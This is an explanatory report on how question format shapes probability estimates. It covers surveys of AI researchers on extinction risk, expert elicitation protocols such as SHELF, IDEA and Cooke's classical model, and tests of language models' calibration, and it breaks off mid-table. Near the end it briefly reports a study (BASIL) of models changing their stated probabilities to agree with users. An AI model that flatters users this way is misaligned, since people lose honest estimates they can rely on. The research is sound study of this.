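| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
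|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No one can hold both views at once. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 1 in 15 million considers it 50 times less likely than a given person's death from lightning. The relative sizes of the risks changed much less, with AI accounting for the equivalent of 40% of the total risk in one version and 50% in the other.

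The difference could be due to the examples as much as to the "1 in X" format. The median for extinction is close to the 1 in 10 million given for becoming president, so people may have used the examples as a scale and placed extinction near the unlikely end. The follow-up was also a separate survey, not a version given to a random half of the participants at the same time. A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or in "1 in X" form, each with or without examples. It could also vary the examples, since a list of common events might raise the answers.

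AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than the others', although they had presumably come across more examples of unlikely events. AI Impacts also knows of only one study with such an extreme result, and notes that even if others replicate it, the lower answers might not be the more reliable ones.

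The point about whole numbers is a good argument that rounding doesn't explain the high answers, but a percentage scale can raise answers in other ways, as the experiment with psychiatric patients showed. The comparison with researchers who have thought more about AI is also weak, because people who consider a danger plausible have more reason to think about it. Still, the survey of college graduates does not justify dividing the researchers' estimates by 750,000, because no comparable experiment on the researchers shows how much their answers would change if the question were asked differently.

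The Forecasting Research Institute planned to look for better ways to elicit low probabilities, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. A basic difficulty, according to the plan, is that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, asking about extinction in any format may raise the estimate.

### A line in place of a blank

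In a Dutch survey about health risks, published in 2018, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman randomly assigned people to type a percentage or mark it on a visual scale from 0% to 100%. Those who used the scale gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%. Printed scales had similarly reduced fifty-fifty answers in the laboratory.

Fewer round numbers do not necessarily mean better estimates. Someone who has no idea may type 50 in a blank but, if asked to mark a line instead, click slightly to one side of the middle and give 47% or 53%. That answer looks more considered, although the person knows no more. Researchers can test estimates of events such as catching the flu within a few months by following up to see whether people who gave higher probabilities were more likely to get it.

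### Why the dates cannot yet be scored

No such check is possible for high-level machine intelligence, and even its arrival would be only weak evidence about which format gives better forecasts. The median answers for the first 20 years were 50% in the fixed-probability group and 30% in the fixed-years group. If it arrives in that time, their Brier scores will be 0.25 and 0.49, so the fixed-probability format will look better. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.25 and 0.09, and the fixed-years format will look better. The 50% forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is above 40%, and the 30% forecast does if it is below, but a single outcome can't show which is the case.

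The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, some of which have been reached. The 2016 participants gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and Zhang and colleagues count this as achieved in March 2020. Their forecast for top-level poker was the middle of 2021, and AI reached that level in July 2019. These two results are weak evidence for the format that produces earlier dates, because the first milestones to be reached will include many that came earlier than forecast. Across all the milestones, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022. Only two were, though the difference could be due to chance.

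Comparing the two formats on every milestone, including those not yet reached, would avoid this problem. But many milestones depend on the same advances, so a burst of progress would make the fixed-probability format look better on most of them at once, and a slowdown would make it look worse. Forty AI milestones are therefore weaker evidence about the formats than forty unrelated questions.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, covered a wider range of topics. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting tasks. The 30 forecasting questions came from a pool based on earlier forecasting tournaments, and all concerned numerical quantities. The probability questions correspond to the fixed-years format and the quantile questions to the fixed-probability format, with a quantity in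 place of a date.

Zhu and colleagues divided the questions into five sets of six and randomized the order in which people received them. Each participant answered two of the sets twice, in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats reversed. This lets us compare one person's answers to the same question in both formats, which we can't do with the surveys of AI researchers. The time between the surveys makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers, but it also allows them to change their minds for good reasons. Once the true values are known, we can check which format was more accurate for these quantities. The result would also be useful evidence about forecasts of dates, though people may find it much harder to imagine a technology that does not yet exist than to forecast a familiar number.

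## Trials of expert elicitation methods on people

Governments and companies often ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how far melting ice will raise the sea. Because the form of a question affects the answer, researchers have written protocols that fix the whole procedure, from the first briefing to the final calculation. Three of the best known are the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare them with two others for use in healthcare. The protocols differ mainly in how they combine experts' answers. In SHELF, the group agrees on one answer. In IDEA, experts discuss the question and then answer privately, and the organizers average those answers. Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on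 test questions.

Researchers have also tested smaller remedies, such as an extra question or an hour of training. These are easier to evaluate because an experiment can change one thing at a time.

### SHELF: agreeing on one answer

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed SHELF, a package of instructions and software, partly so that people without training could run a competent elicitation. Suppose a city wants to know what it will cost to repair a bridge. A SHELF workshop would go roughly like this:

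1. The organizers summarize the evidence in a dossier, and the experts practice judging probabilities. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, British guidance on predicting how long patients will survive, includes both steps.
2. Each expert privately describes the possible costs. One way is to give quartiles, three values that divide the possible costs into four equally likely parts. In the "roulette" method, the expert instead distributes chips over a row of bins.
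3. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a curve and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts discuss why they differ.
5. The group agrees on the probability of a few statements, such as that the repair will cost more than $2 million.
6. The facilitator fits a final curve and asks whether the group accepts what it implies.

The experts try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would think after hearing the whole discussion. They don't have to end up with the same belief themselves. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers this idea. An engineer who expects high costs can accept that such an observer would give some weight to a colleague's lower estimate. Switching from quartiles to probabilities makes it harder for the group to simply average their private figures.

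Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the method's aim as a consensus reached through guided discussion. A senior or confident person may dominate that discussion. The standard procedure also has no scored test questions, so the experts' accuracy may remain unknown.

### IDEA: estimating, discussing and estimating again

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), the organizers recruit a diverse group of experts, who investigate the questions, clarify what they mean, and privately give best guesses and ranges. The experts then see how their answers compare with everyone else's, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Hemming's *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the last step, in which each expert makes a second anonymous estimate and the organizers combine these. The discussion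 can clear up a misunderstanding or bring out a fact that some experts overlooked, and because the second estimate is private, they can disagree with a forceful colleague.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested a method in which people answer questions, discuss them in a group, and then answer again. They randomly divided 76 participants, some much more expert than others, into eight groups that worked remotely. Participants made judgments about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The group averages almost always beat individual answers, and judgments improved after the discussion. But all the groups followed the same protocol, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from having a second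 try.

### Cooke's model: testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's classical model treats each expert's probability judgments as a statistical hypothesis to test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten test questions from their field. The organizers know the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them, but the experts should not know them. For each question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

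Two hypothetical engineers, Carla and Dev, answer ten test questions about the cost of past repairs. Dev's ranges are half as wide as Carla's.

| | Below the 5% quantile | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first step is to measure how far each engineer's results depart from the expected ones:

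D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. D is 0.89 for Carla and 15.0 for Dev. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Under the standard approximation (a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom), the score is 0.83 for Carla and 0.002 for Dev. Hanea and Nane (2021) use the same two patterns of results as examples in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* and note that 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions.

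The second step is to measure how informative the ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a background range that covers all the experts' answers and a little more. Suppose Carla's 90% ranges take up the middle 40% of the background range and Dev's take up the middle 20%, with the median at the center. Their information scores are

Carla: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55
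Dev: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.46 for Carla and 0.002 for Dev, so Carla gets more than 99% of the weight, even though Dev is twice as informative. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that this is deliberate: information scores in a panel usually vary by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so nobody can make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.05, Carla alone determines the answers to the questions of interest.

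When several experts have weight, the model averages their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the probabilities keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

### How well the weights do on new questions

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The true answers to the questions of interest are seldom known soon enough to check the weights, so Cooke and his colleagues used the test questions. They set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, repeating this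 for every possible split. Cooke's weights got a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 1 in 5 million.

The improvement came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. The average calibration score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Since even a perfectly calibrated expert averages only 0.5, this small loss may be worth accepting for much more informative forecasts. But someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence has less reason to prefer Cooke's weights.

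The weights can also be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, which gives 560 possible sets of 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight with at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

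Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions when time allows. They describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed in only four of their medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the score depends on which interval contains the true value, not on how close the median is to it. They warn against reading much into such a difference, but the weights are proportional to the score, so the less accurate expert would get about twice as much weight.

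Cooke's weights improve best guesses only a little. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians produced typical errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of a combined distribution with Cooke's weights, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of one with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions, and Cooke's weights reduced the remaining error by about 12%.

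Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts really are better than others by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels, and luck would produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues take this as evidence against equal weights, which goes too far, because equal weights may still do better if ten questions are too few to measure the differences in skill well.

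In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one test question at a time. They found that combining experts with either Cooke's weights or equal weights beat relying on the best expert, but that Cooke's weights no longer clearly beat equal ones.

None of these tests can show whether skill on the test questions carries over to the questions of interest. An engineer who knows what repairs cost last year may be no better than others at predicting costs in 2080. Skill may not even carry over between formats. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They therefore advise asking the test questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest.

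### Rating a range after giving it

The ranges people give for unknown quantities are usually too narrow, perhaps because people recall only a few examples. In the usual three-point question, experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for a confidence level set in advance, such as 80%. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step question in which experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

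To compare the answers, researchers convert every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 30 and 70. Stretching the range by a factor of 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 23 to 77. This rule is approximate. If the expert's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the range should grow by 52% rather than 33%, to about 20 to 80.

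Speirs-Bridge and co-authors report three studies in which 21, 24 and 34 experts estimated rates of infectious disease or the size of marine animal populations. With the four-step question, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. This overconfidence of 11.9 points is much less than in most earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and questions. The two later studies compared the four-step question directly with the three-point question. The four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

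The small-sample explanation of narrow ranges doesn't clearly predict that the four-step question will help. People who rate a range right after making it probably still have the same few examples in mind, and most of those lie inside it. The four-step question may simply help because it lets people say they are only 60% sure, rather than requiring them to imagine an 80% range.

### A probability for every bin

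Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole scale into bins and asked people for the probability that the answer was in each one. The probabilities had to add up to 100%. To get a 90% range, the researchers started with the most probable bin and added neighboring bins until the total reached 90%, using part of the last bin if necessary. The table shows how often 90% ranges contained the true value.

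| Question | Participants | Range stated directly | Range from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 16 US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

Each person used only one of the two methods in the Washington experiment, but both in the other two experiments. The centers of the ranges were no closer to the truth with bins, so people's best guesses did not improve. The ranges were wider with bins, and for the presidents they were 36 years wide instead of 18.

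The evidence from temperatures is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because all the Pittsburgh forecasts were for days with highs between 67 and 73 degrees. In effect, a hundred people forecast one outcome. The questions about presidents are a better test because the election years were spread over the century. In that experiment, people who had used the bins also gave wider ranges when they later stated them directly (21 years on average, compared with 16 for people who had not used the bins). They may therefore have learned from using the bins to consider more possibilities.

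The bins also influence the answers. If people start by giving every bin an equal share, as in the experiments on lists of outcomes, their ranges will be wider even if the bins don't make them think of anything new. In the Washington experiment, people who saw ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and people who saw 20 bins over the same scale gave some to 6.4. They would have needed to use 8.4 to cover the same range of temperatures, so the finer bins led to narrower ranges.

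Hu and Simmons (2023) dispute that filling in bins makes people less confident. In ten studies, participants made predictions, such as the results of sports games, and then expressed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets. Those who first assigned probabilities to all the possible outcomes usually became more overconfident, perhaps because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher may be able to calculate a better range from someone's bins even if that person does not become less confident in a prediction.

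### Averaging two guesses

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Half of them had to guess again immediately, without warning, and the other half guessed again three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

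Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose someone's guesses are 3 points too high on average and vary around that level with a standard deviation of 4. The average squared error of a single guess is 3² + 4² = 25. Averaging two independent guesses halves only the random part, which gives 9 + 8 = 17. Averaging more guesses can't bring the error below 9. People remember their first guess, so two guesses in a row are far from independent, which probably explains why waiting between guesses helped.

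Combining different people's answers can help with ranges too. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalyzed data from two earlier studies and found that several simple rules for combining ranges reduced overconfidence. One rule, "enveloping", produces a range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. This range will contain the truth more often than any one person's range, but with enough people it may become too wide to be useful.

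### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the researchers graded these forecasts with the Brier score. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short forecasting course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

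Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that a forecasting course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because it combines random assignment with many real events whose outcomes became known. But the course taught several techniques at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Forecasters who learn to look up base rates also improve their evidence, not only how they express their existing beliefs.

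### Making use of incoherence

A forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other has made at least one mistake, and an organizer can detect this before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose an engineer says there is a 30% chance that a bridge will close and an 80% chance that it will stay open. The nearest coherent answers, measured by the sum of the squared changes, are 25% and 75%. Large adjustments are also a warning sign, so the organizer can give less weight to people whose answers need them.

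Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked related questions alongside the main one, adjusted each person's answers so that they were consistent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. The adjustment also helps when people write 50% to mean that they have no idea. If someone gives 50% to each of four competing outcomes, the total is 200%, and the adjustment reduces each answer to 25%.

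Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested 50 intelligence analysts on a problem with a calculable answer. The half trained in a method that intelligence agencies recommend for comparing hypotheses did slightly worse than the others. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to make them coherent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging alone would have produced part of that reduction.

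Coherence is only an indirect sign of accuracy. Ana, the coherent but badly calibrated weather forecaster, would get full weight because her answers need no adjustment. Someone who notices that the questions are related can also make the answers add up without thinking any harder about the event.

### Paying for honest answers

A proper scoring rule should elicit honest reports from people who care only about their average payment, because any departure from their true credence makes their expected score worse. Someone who dislikes risk, however, may shade a report toward 50% so that the payment depends less on what happens. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) solves this problem in theory by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two possible results, people who want the prize should maximize their chance of winning, whatever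 they think about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule in a case where they knew what an honest answer would be. They told students the probability that a red urn, and not a blue one, had been selected, and then asked for that probability. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. If the true probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning is

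1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

which is highest when q = p. The table shows what a student could expect when the probability of red was 80%.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the expected score by only one point and raises the score by 15 points if the urn turns out to be blue. That may seem worthwhile to someone who considers the two urns separately.

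Danz and colleagues gave different amounts of information to groups of about 60 students each over ten rounds. All the groups had the same payment rule and heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

| What students learned about the payment rule | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
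| The chances of winning, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The chances of winning, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Explaining the incentives in figures nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Without the calculator, the extra false reports were mostly too close to 50%. Another group got no details at first but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In a separate test, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of stating a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Risk aversion did not predict who gave false reports.

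This bias can change a study's conclusion. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on competition, men and women estimated their chance of coming first. When nobody saw the estimates, men's were 15 points higher than those of women with the same performance. When people saw them, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

The experiment tested the effect of explaining the incentives and not of paying people, since every group had the same incentives. Danz and colleagues cite other research in which paying for accuracy improved answers. Payment may still do little for some tasks. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that complicated payment rules did not always produce better data than plain unpaid questions, according to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

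An organizer could tell people that honest answers pay best and give the details only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students in the group without details asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people don't understand them. They suggest asking simpler questions with clearer rewards, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above 30%. This trades precision for more honest answers.

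### Matching the remedy to the fault

A remedy for one fault may do nothing for another, so the table sorts these remedies by the fault each is mainly meant to correct.

| Fault | Typical sign | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motivation | People answer carelessly, or shade their answers to suit the reward | Proper scoring rules, with a plain statement that honesty pays best |
| Narrow recall | Answers change when people have to consider more possibilities | Evidence dossier, group discussion, probabilities for every bin, training in base rates |
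| Awkward answer scale | Equivalent formats give different answers | The four-step question, bins, coherence adjustment for answers of "fifty-fifty" |
| Random error | The same person gives different answers to the same question | Averaging two guesses or several people, coherence adjustment |
| Lasting bias | Errors go the same way on many questions with known answers | Training, Cooke's weights, recalibration |

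Bins appear twice because the experiments cannot separate the effect of wider recall from that of the scale. Cooke's weights help against a lasting bias only if some of the experts don't have it. In a Spanish study listed by Cooke, the panel's calibration score was about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with Cooke's weights, so both combinations were very poorly calibrated.

If all the experts share a bias, the organizer can try recalibration, correcting their answers based on how they did on earlier questions with known answers. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, propose a statistical model for this with quantiles. As a simple example, suppose an engineer's 80% ranges contain the true value only half the time and the errors are normally distributed around the best guess. Making the ranges 1.9 times as wide would bring the hit rate to 80%. But if the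 estimate of 50% comes from only ten questions, the engineer's true hit rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the right correction could be anything from a large one to none.

Asking more people doesn't correct for an awkward scale, because the scale shifts their answers in the same direction. Many judgments of the same psychiatric patients averaged 44% on one scale and 12% on another. An organizer who had used only one of the scales would have had to ask in a second format or wait for outcomes to discover the problem.

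## Experiments on how question format changes a language model's answers

Language models also give conflicting answers to equivalent questions, and small and older models do so often. The strongest models of 2026 are much more consistent when they state a probability, pick a probability word or make a decision, though several of the findings below come only from models released in 2024 or earlier. Even recent models are poor at giving ranges. Those given by the leading models of late 2025 missed the true value more than half the time.

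### Written numbers and token probabilities

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the probabilities written by chat models, which have extra training for conversation, were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites this result as a reason to ask models for probabilities directly. It also criticizes the alternative of computing the probability of a whole sentence, because the result depends on the sentence's wording and length. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a claim that takes six tokens gets 1/64 and a paraphrase that takes eight gets 1/256, even if both are true in the same circumstances.

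Other researchers trust written numbers less. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, which concluded that written confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. The evidence covers different models, questions and ways of reading token probabilities, so neither conclusion should be treated as a general rule.

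Outside researchers cannot compare token probabilities with written numbers for some of the strongest current models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider of the frontier model Astra rejects requests for token probabilities, which leaves only written numbers. The researchers wanted a second model to take over when the first model's confidence in checking a claim was low, so they had to put a cheaper model with a usable probability first and Astra second.

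A model's token probabilities can also be inconsistent with its answers about simple games of chance. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions about probability as unfinished texts. For example, a question might ask for the chance of heads after three heads in a row. The matching text would describe the three tosses and stop just before the fourth result, where "heads" and "tails" should each get 50%. Models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but their token probabilities in the unfinished texts often differed significantly from the true chances. One source of error was the influence of earlier independent events, such as the three tosses.

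That doesn't necessarily mean the models fail to apply what they have learned. Writers may be more likely to describe a streak that breaks than one that continues, and a model trained to predict text would reproduce this pattern.

### Round numbers and extreme answers

Language models tend to write probabilities as round numbers. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that most of the probabilities were between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of five. An example from Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, shows the same pattern in the token probabilities for a single answer. The model assigned a probability of 80.3% to "95", 17.9% to "90" and only 1% to "98".

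Rounding alone usually does little harm. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. It does more harm for very unlikely events, because 0.1% and 2% both round to zero. Extreme answers also do more harm. If the evidence supports 60% and the model writes 95%, the expected score is worse by 0.35², or about 0.12.

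The high answers may also contain little information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes a study in which models' written confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. Newer models that reason before answering still have this problem. Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that they rarely give values in the middle of the scale.

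### Claims, negations and narrower claims

Freedman and Toni tested whether models' probabilities obey three rules. They had GPT-4o write claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and checked them by hand. Each of the 517 claims came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. Under the rules, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, the specific version should get a lower probability than the original, and the general version should get a higher one.

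Seven models wrote a percentage for each claim, and the researchers averaged five answers. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they also calculated a token-weighted number by averaging the five most likely numbers at the point where the model writes its answer, weighted by token probability. In the example above, the result is 94%.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, written | GPT-4o mini, token-weighted | GPT-4o, written | GPT-4o, token-weighted |
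|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim gets a lower probability | 62.7% | 71.2% | 66% | 76% |
| General claim gets a higher probability | 77.1% | 82.5% | 74% | 83% |
| Claim and negation miss 100% by more than 10 points | 52.9% | 54.9% | 59% | 58% |

Token-weighted numbers did better on the first two tests, but possibly only because they have decimals, which make ties rare. A model that writes 85% for both a claim and its narrower version fails, because the test requires a strict difference. Even breaking the ties at random would raise the score, since about half of the pairs would end up in the correct order. On the third test, where ties don't matter, the two methods did about equally well.

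The smaller models were worse. Llama 3's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 94% of pairs. Random variation between answers could explain some of these errors, though averaging five answers should have reduced that variation. Telling the models to think step by step lowered GPT-4o's share of such errors only from 59% to 56% and did not help GPT-4o mini. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

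### Yes or no, or a point on a scale

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared yes-or-no answers with ratings. They gave five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, profiles of survey respondents to imitate. In one task, the models judged 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", by either supporting or opposing each one or rating their support from 0 to 10. In the other, they judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. The researchers counted any rating above the middle of the scale as support in the first task and as positive in the second.

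| Format | Share supporting the statement or calling the headline positive |
|---|---|
| **Statements** | |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" for support, "No" for oppose | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 for support, 1 for oppose | 58.7% |
| **Headlines** | |
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| The letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
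| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The models seem to have two biases. They gave more negative judgments when they had only two options, even when the options were neutral letters. They also preferred the word "No", which explains why they classified so many more headlines as positive when asked whether a headline was negative. People may have the opposite tendency. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Honduran households were 13% more likely to say yes when the question offered only two options.

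These experiments tested value judgments and readings of tone, not probabilities. But researchers often estimate a model's credence from the token probability of "Yes", and a preference for "No" would lower that estimate for every claim. Also asking about the claim's negation would reveal this bias, because the two probabilities of "Yes" would add up to less than 100%.

### Sixteen ways to ask a newer model

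Smolin and Wilder ran a broader test on nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, one requesting a number, one a choice among five ranges, and one a rating in words. The other thirteen asked for a decision, and twelve of those stated a probability threshold, a bet, or how bad each of the two possible errors would be.

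The researchers then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They estimated this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

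Asking for a single written probability worked nearly as well as asking all the questions, giving more than 90% of their predictive power above chance in the best models. For instance, if the full set of answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the written probability alone would order at least 86% correctly. The written probability was considerably worse at predicting what weak models would do.

A model can act predictably without following its instructions. For example, a model told to act when the chance is above 33% might always use 50% as its threshold instead. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the probability at which each model switched. In weaker models, the switching point depended on the wording and was often higher when acting meant placing a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. This suggests that format matters less for capable models, but it doesn't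 show that the preference for "No" that Lu and colleagues reported has disappeared, because the questions were different.

Even so, one answer from one conversation can be misleading. Smolin and Wilder had two of the less capable models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case from scratch five times, then sampled several probabilities from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

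### "If we asked you ten times"

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their probabilities to agree with the user. Models gave these probabilities either as a percentage or as the number of times out of ten they would call a statement true. The second format takes less computation than actually asking a model the same question ten times.

The researchers measured coherence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model says that a negotiation has a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It also says that a friendly opening has an 80% chance if there will be a deal and a 40% chance if there won't. After a friendly opening, the chance of a deal should be

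(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

If the model's answer is 90%, the error is 0.23. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for prompts that didn't mention anyone's opinion.

| Model | Percentage | Times out of ten |
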